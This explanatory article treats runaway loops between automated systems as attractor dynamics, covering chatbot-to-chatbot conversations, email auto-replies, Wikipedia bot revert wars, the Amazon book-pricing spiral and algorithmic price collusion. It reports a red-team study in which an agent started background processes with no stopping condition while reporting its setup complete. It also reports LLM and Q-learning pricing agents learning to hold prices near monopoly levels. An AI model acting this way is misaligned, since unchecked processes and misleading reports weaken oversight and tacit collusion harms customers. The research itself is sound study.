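# Runaway conversation loops between chatbots as attractor dynamics

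## How can chatbots form a loop, and what is an attractor?

A runaway conversation loop is an exchange between automated systems that continues without a human and eventually produces nothing new. It can start whenever one program's output becomes another's input and the second program replies. Email auto-replies, pricing software and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can all form such loops. Researchers often use the word "attractor" for the state that a conversation between language models ends up in. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies things that change step by step according to a rule.

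The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), by aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, gives a small example of a loop. The experimenters connected two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and started them on the subject of climbing. One copy asked what sort of climbing the other did and offered to tailor some advice. The other replied that it didn't climb and made the same offer. They moved on to why a V5 (a difficulty rating for short climbs) in one gym is worth a V7 in another, and then to how to settle an argument about this politely. One copy drafted a line to use on a stranger, and the other sent it back. They shortened it, and by the end every turn from both copies consisted of the same words, "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale."

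A commenter's friend who knows climbing read the climbing conversations and said they sounded like people who had read a great deal about the sport but never done it. Another commenter pointed out that climbers do complain about grades, so the subject is realistic enough, but two climbers wouldn't keep reciting the same line to each other. This kind of repetition seems to be common between language models. According to the forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, two models with no particular instructions and no source of variety will usually fall into a repetitive loop quickly.

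### How a model writes a turn

A language model takes in text, called the context, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word; Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, gives a rough scale of 0.75 English words per token. The context holds the conversation so far and usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user typically doesn't see.

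Inside, the model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sampling temperature $T$ controls how often the software draws a less likely token. If the top two tokens differ by 2 in score, the higher-scoring one is about 7 times as likely as the other at $T = 1$, 55 times as likely at $T = 0.5$, and less than 3 times as likely at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches 1. The software draws one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the turn is complete. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes generation in this form, as a rule that maps a context to a random longer one.

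So every turn already contains a small loop. Farid also notes that generation never changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. After twenty rounds of "Grades are local," the two copies of GPT-5.2 are therefore exactly the same models they were at the start, and any change between them is in the text.

A second climbing experiment suggests how much the text can affect where a conversation goes. aryaj and colleagues kept the same weights but used a system prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers, decision trees and the like, and asked for natural talk. In three runs the models stayed on climbing and discussed it in technical detail, including which way to turn the hips on a steep wall. Three runs with a long list of bans aren't enough to identify which instruction made the difference, but they show that the earlier ending was not the only possible one.

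### Closing the loop

A model writes its turn and stops, so a separate program, called the harness, has to pass that turn to the next speaker. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* (Zhang, 2026) uses a harness of about 300 lines of code, about ten of which form the loop. The harness first sends "Hello there" to the first model as a user message. It records the model's reply in that model's history under the label "assistant" and in the second model's history under the label "user". The second model's answer goes back to the first as the next user message, and the exchange continues until Zhang presses a key to stop it.

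The two histories therefore contain the same words with the labels swapped. Each model always responds as an assistant helping a user, even though there is no user. This is probably why, at the start of the climbing dialogue, each copy kept asking the other for details so that it could tailor its help.

None of the ten lines checks whether the conversation is over. When Zhang ran the harness on Anthropic's Claude models, the models wrote farewells for dozens of turns, because each goodbye reached the other side as a new message to answer. In one conversation that aryaj and colleagues recorded, two copies of Claude sent each other blank turns, and the harness delivered those too. That conversation ended when it reached the 30-turn limit the experimenters had set.

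Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call a loop between two instances of the same model "self-play" and a loop between different models "mixed-play". A loop can also form with only one model. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied loops in which a program adds an instruction such as "Rewrite the following" to a text, sends it to a model, and then does the same with the model's output.

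The harness also determines what the next speaker reads. Kaplanski separates this choice, the context-update rule, from the model. An append rule adds the new turn to the end of the existing text, while a replace rule keeps only the new turn. A harness can also append and then keep only the most recent text; Kaplanski's main experiments kept the last 12,000 characters.

The effect of inserting a paragraph about cookery into the climbing dialogue depends on how the harness updates the context. If the harness replaces the context with that paragraph, the next speaker sees only cookery, so the conversation changes subject whatever the model is like. If the harness appends the paragraph, the earlier lines about climbing grades still influence the next reply. With a 12,000-character limit, the paragraph eventually drops out of the context, which took 10 to 15 steps in Kaplanski's loops. The claim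 that a model gets stuck easily is therefore incomplete without the update rule.

### The loop as a map

All of this fits into one line:

$$x(t+1) = F(x(t))$$

Here $x(t)$ is the text that the next speaker receives at turn $t$. Applying $F$ means that the model writes a turn, and the harness then applies its update rule and swaps the labels to produce the text for the following speaker. Self-play with identical settings uses the same $F$ for both speakers, while mixed-play alternates between two.

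The text $x(t)$ is the *state*, meaning whatever $F$ needs in order to produce the next step. The sequence of states from a given start is a *trajectory*. A *fixed point* is a state that $F$ sends back unchanged. These ideas are easier to see with numbers than with conversations, so take the rule

$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + 1.$$

Start at 10 and the trajectory runs 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Start at −6 and it runs −2, 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75. Both are closing in on 2, which is the fixed point, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2. Subtracting 2 from each side of the rule shows why:

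$$x(t+1) - 2 = 0.5\,(x(t) - 2)$$

The distance to 2 halves at every step, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. If something knocks the value from 2 to 5, the next two steps bring it back toward 2, first to 3.5 and then to 2.75.

That makes 2 an *attractor*: a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Not every fixed point is an attractor. The rule $x(t+1) = 2x(t) - 2$ also leaves 2 unchanged, but from 2.01 it moves to 2.02, 2.04 and 2.08, and never returns. Similarly, a conversation that repeats itself meets only part of the definition. To be an attractor, the loop must also be reached from other openings and resume after someone interrupts it.

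An attractor can contain more than one state. Suppose two speakers take turns changing a number, where the first halves it and adds 1, and the second halves it and adds 4. Starting from 0, the exchange goes 1, 4.5, 3.25, 5.63, 3.81, 5.91, and it ends up alternating between 4 and 6 from any starting number. An attractor that repeats a fixed sequence of states is a *limit cycle*, and one with two states is a 2-cycle. The state here has to include whose turn it is. Applied repeatedly on its own, the first rule would settle at 2 and the second at 8. The pair settles at neither, so you can't predict how the exchange will behave directly from how each participant behaves alone.

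The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. Under the halving rule, every number is in the basin of 0. Under a rule that squares the number each time, only numbers strictly between −1 and 1 are, so 0.9 shrinks towards 0 and 1.1 grows without limit. Two starting numbers on opposite sides of the basin's edge can be as close together as you like and still have different outcomes.

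### Where text departs from the numbers

Applying these definitions to chatbots raises two difficulties. One is that under an append rule the context keeps growing, so the state never recurs, however repetitive the turns are. Farid avoids this by treating statements about loops as statements about the most recent tokens only. If the context has a length limit, the problem eventually disappears. The two sentences about grades total roughly 50 characters, so after about 240 repetitions they would fill a 12,000-character window, and from then on each speaker would receive the same text every time.

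The other difficulty is chance, because at any temperature above zero the same context can lead to different turns. A pattern that looks permanent may only be *metastable*, meaning that it lasts a long time but will eventually break. A pattern with a 1% chance of breaking at each turn would survive 30 turns about three times in four, and 500 turns less than once in a hundred, so 30 turns are too few to distinguish it from a pattern that never breaks.

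Most authors in this area know this and use the word "attractor" carefully. Tacheny describes the paper's definitions as operational and says the classical theory does not supply them. Ko and Geiping measured where self-play debates between various models end up, and they call those end regions "attractor-like".

Strict attractors exist in language models under special conditions. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) removed both difficulties. The prompt stayed fixed and the fed-back part never grew. Instead of drawing random tokens, Jones fed back the average of the model's numerical codes for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the loop a map in the full mathematical sense. Depending on the temperature and on a push that Jones applied inside the network, the loop settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically.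 For one small model, Jones proved that a 2-cycle and a 3-cycle both attract at the same setting, so the starting state decides which one the loop ends in. The proof shows that a trained network can have attractors and basins in the textbook sense. Jones states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, so the proof does not settle whether the climbing dialogue has an attractor.

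### The rule and the supply

Jones calls the loop an *autonomous* map, which in mathematics means only that its rule stays the same from step to step and takes no input from outside. An autonomous system can still need a supply of something, such as energy, to keep going. A marble rolling around in a bowl follows an unchanging rule and needs no supply; friction slows it until it comes to rest. A pendulum clock also follows an unchanging rule, but it stays on its limit cycle only while a falling weight supplies energy. Systems that depend on a supply or condition from outside are called *driven*, so the clock is both driven and, in the mathematical sense, autonomous.

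A chatbot loop in self-play resembles the clock. $F$ stays the same because the weights, the system prompt and the update rule don't change. But each turn happens only because the harness calls the model and a data centre supplies the electricity. If someone stops the program, the repetition of "Grades are local." stops too, however stable the pattern was.

The weights, the harness and the power are all in place before the first turn, but the models write most of the transcript as they go, and every later turn depends on it. The loop may therefore help create the conditions that keep it going. If it does, it would be to some degree *self-maintaining*, like an organism and unlike a marble, which settles at the bottom of a bowl it did nothing to make.

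## How do automatic replies between bots become endless?

Email programs fell into loops long before anyone connected two language models. Suppose Ana emails Ben just before she goes on holiday, and Ben is already away. Ben's email program automatically replies that he is out of the office. Ana's program responds with her own out-of-office message, which triggers Ben's again. The exchange continues because each program replies to every message it receives, regardless of its content, and each reply triggers another.

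*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard, describes this loop and a worse one called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes a program to send several, and each of those triggers the same fault again.

Moore's basic rule is that a responder must not blindly answer every message. Automatic replies should carry a header field called Auto-Submitted, which marks them as sent by a program, and responders should not answer messages marked this way. An out-of-office program should send the same notice to the same person no more than once every seven days or so. It can also leave the return address empty, since the standard forbids replies to an empty address. An automatic reply should also generally go to only one recipient. This rule prevents one message from turning into many, but it wouldn't help Ana and Ben, whose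 programs already write to one address each.

### How many replies does a message draw?

Suppose $N$ bots share a channel, and each answers any other bot's message with probability $p$. A message reaches $N-1$ other bots, so the average number of replies it draws is

$$R = (N-1)\,p$$

Each reply draws another $R$ replies on average, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected length of the whole thread, including the first message, is

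$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

This is the standard arithmetic of branching processes, which epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. Moore doesn't use it, and it gives a somewhat simplified picture of bots because it assumes that $p$ stays constant and each bot decides independently.

Two bots with $p = 0.9$ give $R = 0.9$ and an expected total of 10 messages. At $p = 0.99$ the expected total is 100. With only two bots, $R$ can't exceed 1, so the messages never multiply. The thread can last a long time, but it lasts forever only if $p$ is exactly 1. The simplest possible rule, answering every message, gives that value.

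Four bots with $p = 0.5$ are more dangerous, even though each ignores half the messages it receives, because $R = 1.5$. On average, the tenth round of replies contains about 58 messages and brings the thread's total to about 171. There is a 1 in 8 chance that none of the other three bots answers the first message, and about 24% of threads eventually die out. The rest grow until something outside the thread stops them.

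Moore's rules change different parts of this formula. A bot that refuses to answer other bots has $p = 0$ for their messages, and in a pair, one such bot ends the loop. In the group of four, one such bot leaves three that still answer each other, which lowers $R$ to 1, the boundary. Two such bots lower it to 0.5. Sending each reply to a single recipient keeps $R$ at or below 1 however many bots there are. The seven-day rule sets $p$ to zero after the first reply, so Ana's and Ben's programs send one notice each and stop.

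A hop limit caps the number of rounds without changing $R$. Each reply carries a counter one higher than the message it answers, and bots ignore any message whose counter has reached the limit. A limit of 20 stops two bots that answer everything after 20 replies, but it still allows the four bots above about 10,000 messages on average, so a group also needs a limit on total messages.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

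Bots can also get stuck in a loop of edits rather than messages, as when two volunteer-run bots on Wikipedia keep undoing each other's changes. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, the average bot had reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor had reverted other humans 3 times. The typical gap between two bots' reverts was a month, and some exchanges went on for years.

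Bots make far more edits than people do, so the totals are a bit misleading. About 2 in every 1,000 bot edits reverted another bot, compared with 79 in every 1,000 for humans. But bots reciprocated more often. Among pairs with any reverts, 46% of the English bot pairs had them in both directions, compared with 9% of the human pairs.

More seriously, a revert may not be a reply to anything the other bot did. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, redid the analysis on seven language editions and then looked at what the bots were doing. In one of their examples, a human editor in 2009 put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old redirect, a page that forwards readers to the current title. Later that year another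 editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, changed the redirect back. By the usual measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But the two bots were running the same code for this job, and each was cleaning up after a person who had renamed the article, so DarknessBot's edit gave Xqbot nothing to respond to.

Of the 561,936 bot-on-bot reverts in articles, 95.8% repaired redirects or links between language editions, and 93.9% drew no revert in return on the same article. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% were genuine conflict, and probably only about 0.5%.

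The 46% figure doesn't contradict this, because it covers everything a pair of bots did across a whole language edition. Two bots that tidy up after human editors on thousands of pages will probably each undo some of the other's work eventually. Tsvetkova and colleagues had traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintain links between languages, and they believed it had ended once a central database took over that job in 2013. The reanalysis gives a more convincing account of the reverts. Most had a close to zero chance of getting a reply, and the back-and-forth continued only as long as people kept renaming articles.

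A few of the loops were real. A bot called Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that gave the same name twice. FrescoBot, which tidied link syntax, shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The links alternated between these two versions, a 2-cycle, from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts.

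A faster loop started in July 2016, when a bug made CyberBot II delete part of a reference it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored the reference, CyberBot II deleted it again, and they repeated this 41 times in four days on one article. Across 15 pages, they reverted each other 396 times. CyberBot II continued to label its edits "Rescuing 1 sources", but the label did not affect AnomieBOT's reverts.

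The bots' developers did not disagree about what the pages should contain in either case. The loops ended when people noticed them and told a developer, who fixed the code. This took more than two years in Mathbot's case.

### Chatbots that answer anything

The Wikipedia loops depended on a coincidence, since each bot had to react to exactly the edit the other made. Language models can loop without one because they can write an answer to almost any text.

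*Meta AI talking to Manychat AI bot* (Boregio, 2024) is a first-hand account of a runaway loop involving a customer-support bot on Instagram. Boregio builds such bots with OpenAI's models and Manychat, a service that automates replies to messages. Most of them send the customer to a salesperson after 5 or 10 exchanges, but one client wanted no limit. Boregio had connected that client's bot to the account's default reply, so it answered every incoming message. One night in August 2024, Meta AI, Meta's own chatbot, messaged the account. Boregio wasn't sure whether someone with access to the account had triggered this by clicking on the Meta AI contact.

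The two bots discussed who might help whom, settled on a topic and had what Boregio calls a "surprisingly productive conversation". When it was time to finish, they kept sending each other increasingly affectionate compliments for about another hour, until Boregio noticed and turned off the automation for that contact. Boregio attributes this to the bots being agreeable and trained to keep people engaged. That may well explain the compliments, but the Manychat bot would have answered any message, so the exchange could end only if Meta AI stopped replying or a person stepped in.

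A better-known case is the relay between two AI agents that supposedly ran for nine days. It comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. These agents were language models with tools that let them act, for example by running programs or sending email, and they talked to people and to each other on the chat platform Discord.

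The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Two of the agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and the owner of one of them, called Flux, panicked and shut it down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more. When $R$ is below 1, every thread dies out, but the channel can still look like a runaway from outside if a person keeps starting new threads.

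The researchers then tried to cause a real loop, and the first three attempts didn't produce a lasting conversation:

- A researcher told an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
- The researcher told Ash to write the time of its last check into the same file it was monitoring. Ash started two background programs that had no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete.
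- The researcher told Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux began answering its own posts as if a second copy of itself had written them, and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

The relay was the fourth attempt. The researcher, who did not own the agents, told Ash and Flux that whenever one of them posted, the other should respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. This instruction pushed $p$ close to 1 for both agents. The opening question was about how agents coordinate. The two agents went on to design a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a cron job (a task that a computer runs on a schedule) to keep checking for new messages from Ash.

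The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and that the owner intervened after more than a week. But according to the paper's later online version, which links to the chat logs, the relay lasted about an hour on 8 February 2026 and ended when the agents stopped their own relay cron jobs.

The later account is probably right. A separate page, Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*, collects the corrections found so far by checking the paper against its logs. The original numbers are also odd for a runaway loop, since 60,000 tokens over nine days is only about 200 words an hour. Someone may have counted the days from the start of the relay to the day of writing and assumed it was still going.

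If the relay did end this way, $p$ fell from nearly 1 to 0 because of something the agents did. Ana's out-of-office program could never do that. So the content of a conversation can matter when the participants are language models, provided they can act on it. Shapira and colleagues also describe an agent that could not. When a researcher pressed Ash to leave the server, Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but still answered each new person who addressed it. Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or stop processing them. The agents in the relay, by contrast, could turn off the jobs that ran it.

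Loops also occur in ordinary software development. In 2024, users of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, reported that letting agents delegate work to each other led to an infinite loop, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on such loops in language-model agents. Shapira and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges across seven such frameworks.

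Developers have applied some of the email safeguards to agents. LangChain, another framework, has a setting that limits how many steps an agent may take. OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Flux, can make agents in a group chat reply only to messages that mention them. If each message mentions at most one agent, this has the same effect as Moore's one-recipient rule, and $R$ can't go above 1.

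Duplicate checks work less well on language models. An out-of-office notice uses the same words every time, so a program can easily recognise it, but a language model can rephrase the same compliment indefinitely. In the climbing dialogue, a check for identical turns would have caught the loop only at the end, when both copies were already repeating "Grades are local."

A program can follow a rule against answering bots only if it can detect which senders are bots. Email has the Auto-Submitted field for this, but in Boregio's case Meta AI appeared as a new subscriber, just as a customer would. Boregio's other clients had a limit of 5 or 10 exchanges, which would have ended the conversation without anyone having to identify Meta AI. The limit would also have cut off customers who still had questions, and this client wanted to let customers chat for as long as they liked.

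## How did two pricing bots push a book to $23 million?

Two pricing programs can form a loop because sellers' prices are public. If each program sets its price based on the other's, each new price triggers another. These loops are easier to analyse than conversations because the programs exchange only prices.

The best-known example involves Peter Lawrence's biology book *The Making of a Fly*. In spring 2011, a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, wanted to buy a spare copy on Amazon. The book was out of print, but fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, along with two new ones. A seller called profnath wanted $1,730,045.91 for one new copy. A seller called bordeebook wanted $2,198,177.95 for the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

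*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that by the following day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By that evening bordeebook's price had reached $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's, the same ratio as on the first day. Eisen kept watching and found that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

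Eisen could see only the prices, so the sellers' reasons are conjecture. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had over 125,000 customer ratings and may have relied on them to attract buyers, planning to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The 27% markup would then cover the cost. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) gives another possible reason from the book trade, that a higher price can suggest a better copy or a better class of seller.

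Either rule would be harmless against a seller who sets prices by hand. If that seller's copy stays at $50, profnath's rule gives $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53, and neither price changes again.

### The price runs away and the ratio doesn't

Let $b(n)$ be bordeebook's price after $n$ rounds, where a round is one update by each seller. Then

$$b(n+1) = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b(n) \approx 1.2684\,b(n)$$

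and therefore $b(n) \approx 1.2684^n\,b(0)$. The price doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln 1.2684 \approx 2.9$ rounds.

Ten rounds multiply the price by about 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 to within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak on 18 April. If the price had grown at the same rate earlier, with nobody intervening, bordeebook's price would have been about $100 some 42 rounds before Eisen's colleague saw it, or roughly six weeks at one round a day.

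A fixed point of this rule has to equal 1.2684 times itself, and only zero does. Zero is unstable because any positive price moves away from it, so the price has no attractor.

Unlike the prices themselves, the ratio between them settles into a 2-cycle. Whenever bordeebook's program runs, the ratio of its price to profnath's becomes 1.270589. When profnath's program runs, the ratio becomes 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. The ratio starts alternating between these two values as soon as each program has run once, whatever positive prices they started from. Eisen saw both halves of the cycle, first a price gap of more than $400,000 and then one of less than $5,000.

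So the loop has an attractor if you measure the ratio but not if you measure the price. The climbing dialogue is similar, since its transcript kept getting longer while the turns stayed the same.

### Other multipliers

The price rises if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, much as the growth of a reply thread depends on $R$. Gregory's example of undercutting is a $49 copy next to a $50 one, a difference of 2%. If two programs each undercut the other by that much, the product is about 0.96 and the price halves about every 17 rounds, which takes less than a day if they reprice hourly. Gregory writes that most book prices do fall this way, often to a penny, and that the sellers then make their profit on shipping. In the equation the price approaches zero, but in practice it stops at the lowest price the seller or the site allows.

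If the product is exactly 1, prices stay where they are. Every price is then a fixed point, but none is an attractor, because if someone raises a price by $10, nothing brings it back down.

The book's price climbed because the markup was much bigger than the discount. With bordeebook's multiplier unchanged, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to stop the rise. A price cap would also have stopped it, but Eisen notes that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, the prices would have settled at $200 and $199.66, and they would have climbed back there after any cut. A cap can therefore give a pricing loop an attractor, even though neither program has a strategy for keeping prices high.

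### The reset of 19 April

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody there had noticed the problem. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, which restored the ratio of 1.270589 in one step, so its rule was evidently the same as before.

The old price had no effect on later prices, because each rule used only the competitor's current price. If both rules had continued unchanged, the price would have passed $23.7 million again after about 51 rounds and kept rising.

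It didn't get that far. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, recorded a price of $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers can't produce this number from $106.23, since they would take bordeebook's price straight from $217.15 to $275.44, so at least one seller had probably changed something. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out by 26 April. Bordeebook was then asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

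### Programs that learn their prices

Profnath's and bordeebook's multipliers did not depend on sales. Nobody was likely to buy the book at $23 million, but that had no effect on the next price. Other pricing programs learn from their profits, and economists have studied whether two such programs can learn to keep prices high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar products and equal costs. In each period, the sellers simultaneously chose from 15 prices, and a formula for customer demand determined their profits. The competitive benchmark, also called the Nash price, is the price at which neither seller can earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly benchmark is the price that maximises their combined profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the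 experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and put the competitive price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price at about 1.925, for a product that costs 1 to supply.

Each seller used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period, which makes 225 rows, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. After each period the program updates one entry:

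$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit it just made and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight given to new information, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit. In their main experiment Calvano and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$. At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest entry, and a session ended when those choices hadn't changed for 100,000 periods.

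Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers gained on average 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. In 64% of sessions both prices became constant, and in another 24% they settled into a 2-cycle. When the sellers gave much less weight to the future, with $\delta = 0.35$, they gained only 16% of that difference.

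Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its price in the next period, and then both prices gradually climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible situations.

Once learning ends, the two tables together form a fixed rule on 225 states, so the long-run prices in those sessions are an attractor in the strict sense, and its basin is the whole set of states. After the forced cut, the learned prices return to their earlier level and stay there. The book case couldn't have shown this because it had no price level to return to. The ratio came back after profnath's cut, but any high price recorded later would have been one the loop was only passing through.

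### Is the return a punishment?

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues believe their programs do this. The rival's response made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices even further in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the system were returning mechanically to its resting point.

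The overshooting argument is weaker than it looks, because an attractor only requires that the system eventually returns, and a lookup table can lower prices before raising them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, turned off learning, and forced price changes in both directions. When they raised one seller's price to the monopoly level, the other seller's price fell in 960 pairs, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and then recovered. The increase would have helped the other seller, yet its price followed the same pattern as after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the effect earlier.

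The likely explanation is that 914 of the 1,024 pairs had only one attractor, and every state led to it. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, as they would in the book loop with a $200 cap. Training still made the return faster and more reliable. Pairs with random tables returned only 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs, and took about 14 steps instead of 5.

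Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also confirmed that the one-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. But a seller that used the best possible plan against its partner's fixed table would earn 17.5% more on average, or 10.4% more in five pairs that they trained under Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped trying alternatives, some of which would have earned more.

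The programs also responded poorly to a rival that punished undercutting. One scripted opponent started at a cooperative price and switched permanently to the competitive price if the other program undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had done so.

The high prices also depended on which bots were paired. Bots that had trained together set prices that were on average 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When they were paired with bots from different training runs, this fell to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the bots kept learning, and profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% before rising again as the new partners adapted.

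These results make it hard to treat recovery alone as evidence of punishment. The rival's response still makes a brief price cut unprofitable, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule could in principle react to price rises as well.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves sufficient conditions for Q-learning sellers to keep prices high without any punishment, which it calls "naive collusion". It also proves conditions under which their strategies include punishment. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), high prices may simply mean that a program failed to learn the best strategy, and a competitor could easily exploit a seller that always prices high.

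Customers pay more in either case, but it is unclear how often Q-learning is the cause. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that real sellers use Q-learning widely.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is awkward to use in a real shop because it needs hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. Language models can set prices straight away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. Each model received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 previous periods, along with the plans and insights it had written in the period before.

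Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and the sellers priced above the competitive level with both. In the first prompt, they repeated the emphasis on long-run profit. In the second, they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units, and they encouraged riskier experiments. The first prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. But when one seller used the first prompt and the other used the second, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

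In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' notes affected their prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier period, replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased the insights. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The insights were erased both times, so the erasure alone can't explain changes in opposite directions, and the content of the plans very probably matters. Profnath's and bordeebook's programs had no comparable notes.

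Fish and colleagues also see signs of reward and punishment in the prices. With the first prompt, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's price tended to be about 0.01 lower in the next period. The seller's own price had a stronger influence. When it was 0.10 lower, the seller's next price tended to be about 0.05 lower.

If these numbers described the whole rule, a dip of 0.10 in both prices would shrink to 0.059 after one period and 0.007 after five, which would make the usual price level an attractor. In the book loop, a dip would grow by 27% each round. The comparison is rough because the fitted relationship explains only about a fifth of the variation in prices and comes from ordinary fluctuations rather than a deliberate disturbance.

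It also can't distinguish punishment from a simple return, for the same reason as with Q-learning. A better test would force one model's price down in some runs and up in others, similar to tests researchers have tried on conversations between models. The simulation suits this test because Fish and colleagues can restart a run from any period and change only one price.

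## Where do open-ended conversations between models end up?

The language models in the pricing simulation had the goal of making a profit. Other experimenters have connected models without giving them a task. The best-known such experiment is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them short, open prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

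### The course of a Claude Opus 4 conversation

In 90–100% of the conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. In one typical example, they greet each other and offer to compare their experiences as AI models. Halfway through, they are praising the conversation, and one says it has moved "from uncertainty to cosmic participation". Near the end, the turns have shrunk to an emoji of folded hands, the word "Namaste" and stage directions such as "[Silence]".

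Other conversations also moved from philosophical discussion to profuse mutual gratitude. By turn 30, most had reached themes like cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank turns. Instances that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, before spiritual themes appeared. Anthropic called the pull toward these themes the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

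Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54. Individual transcripts can differ a lot from these averages. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total, and the other 199 averaged fewer than 1.5 each.

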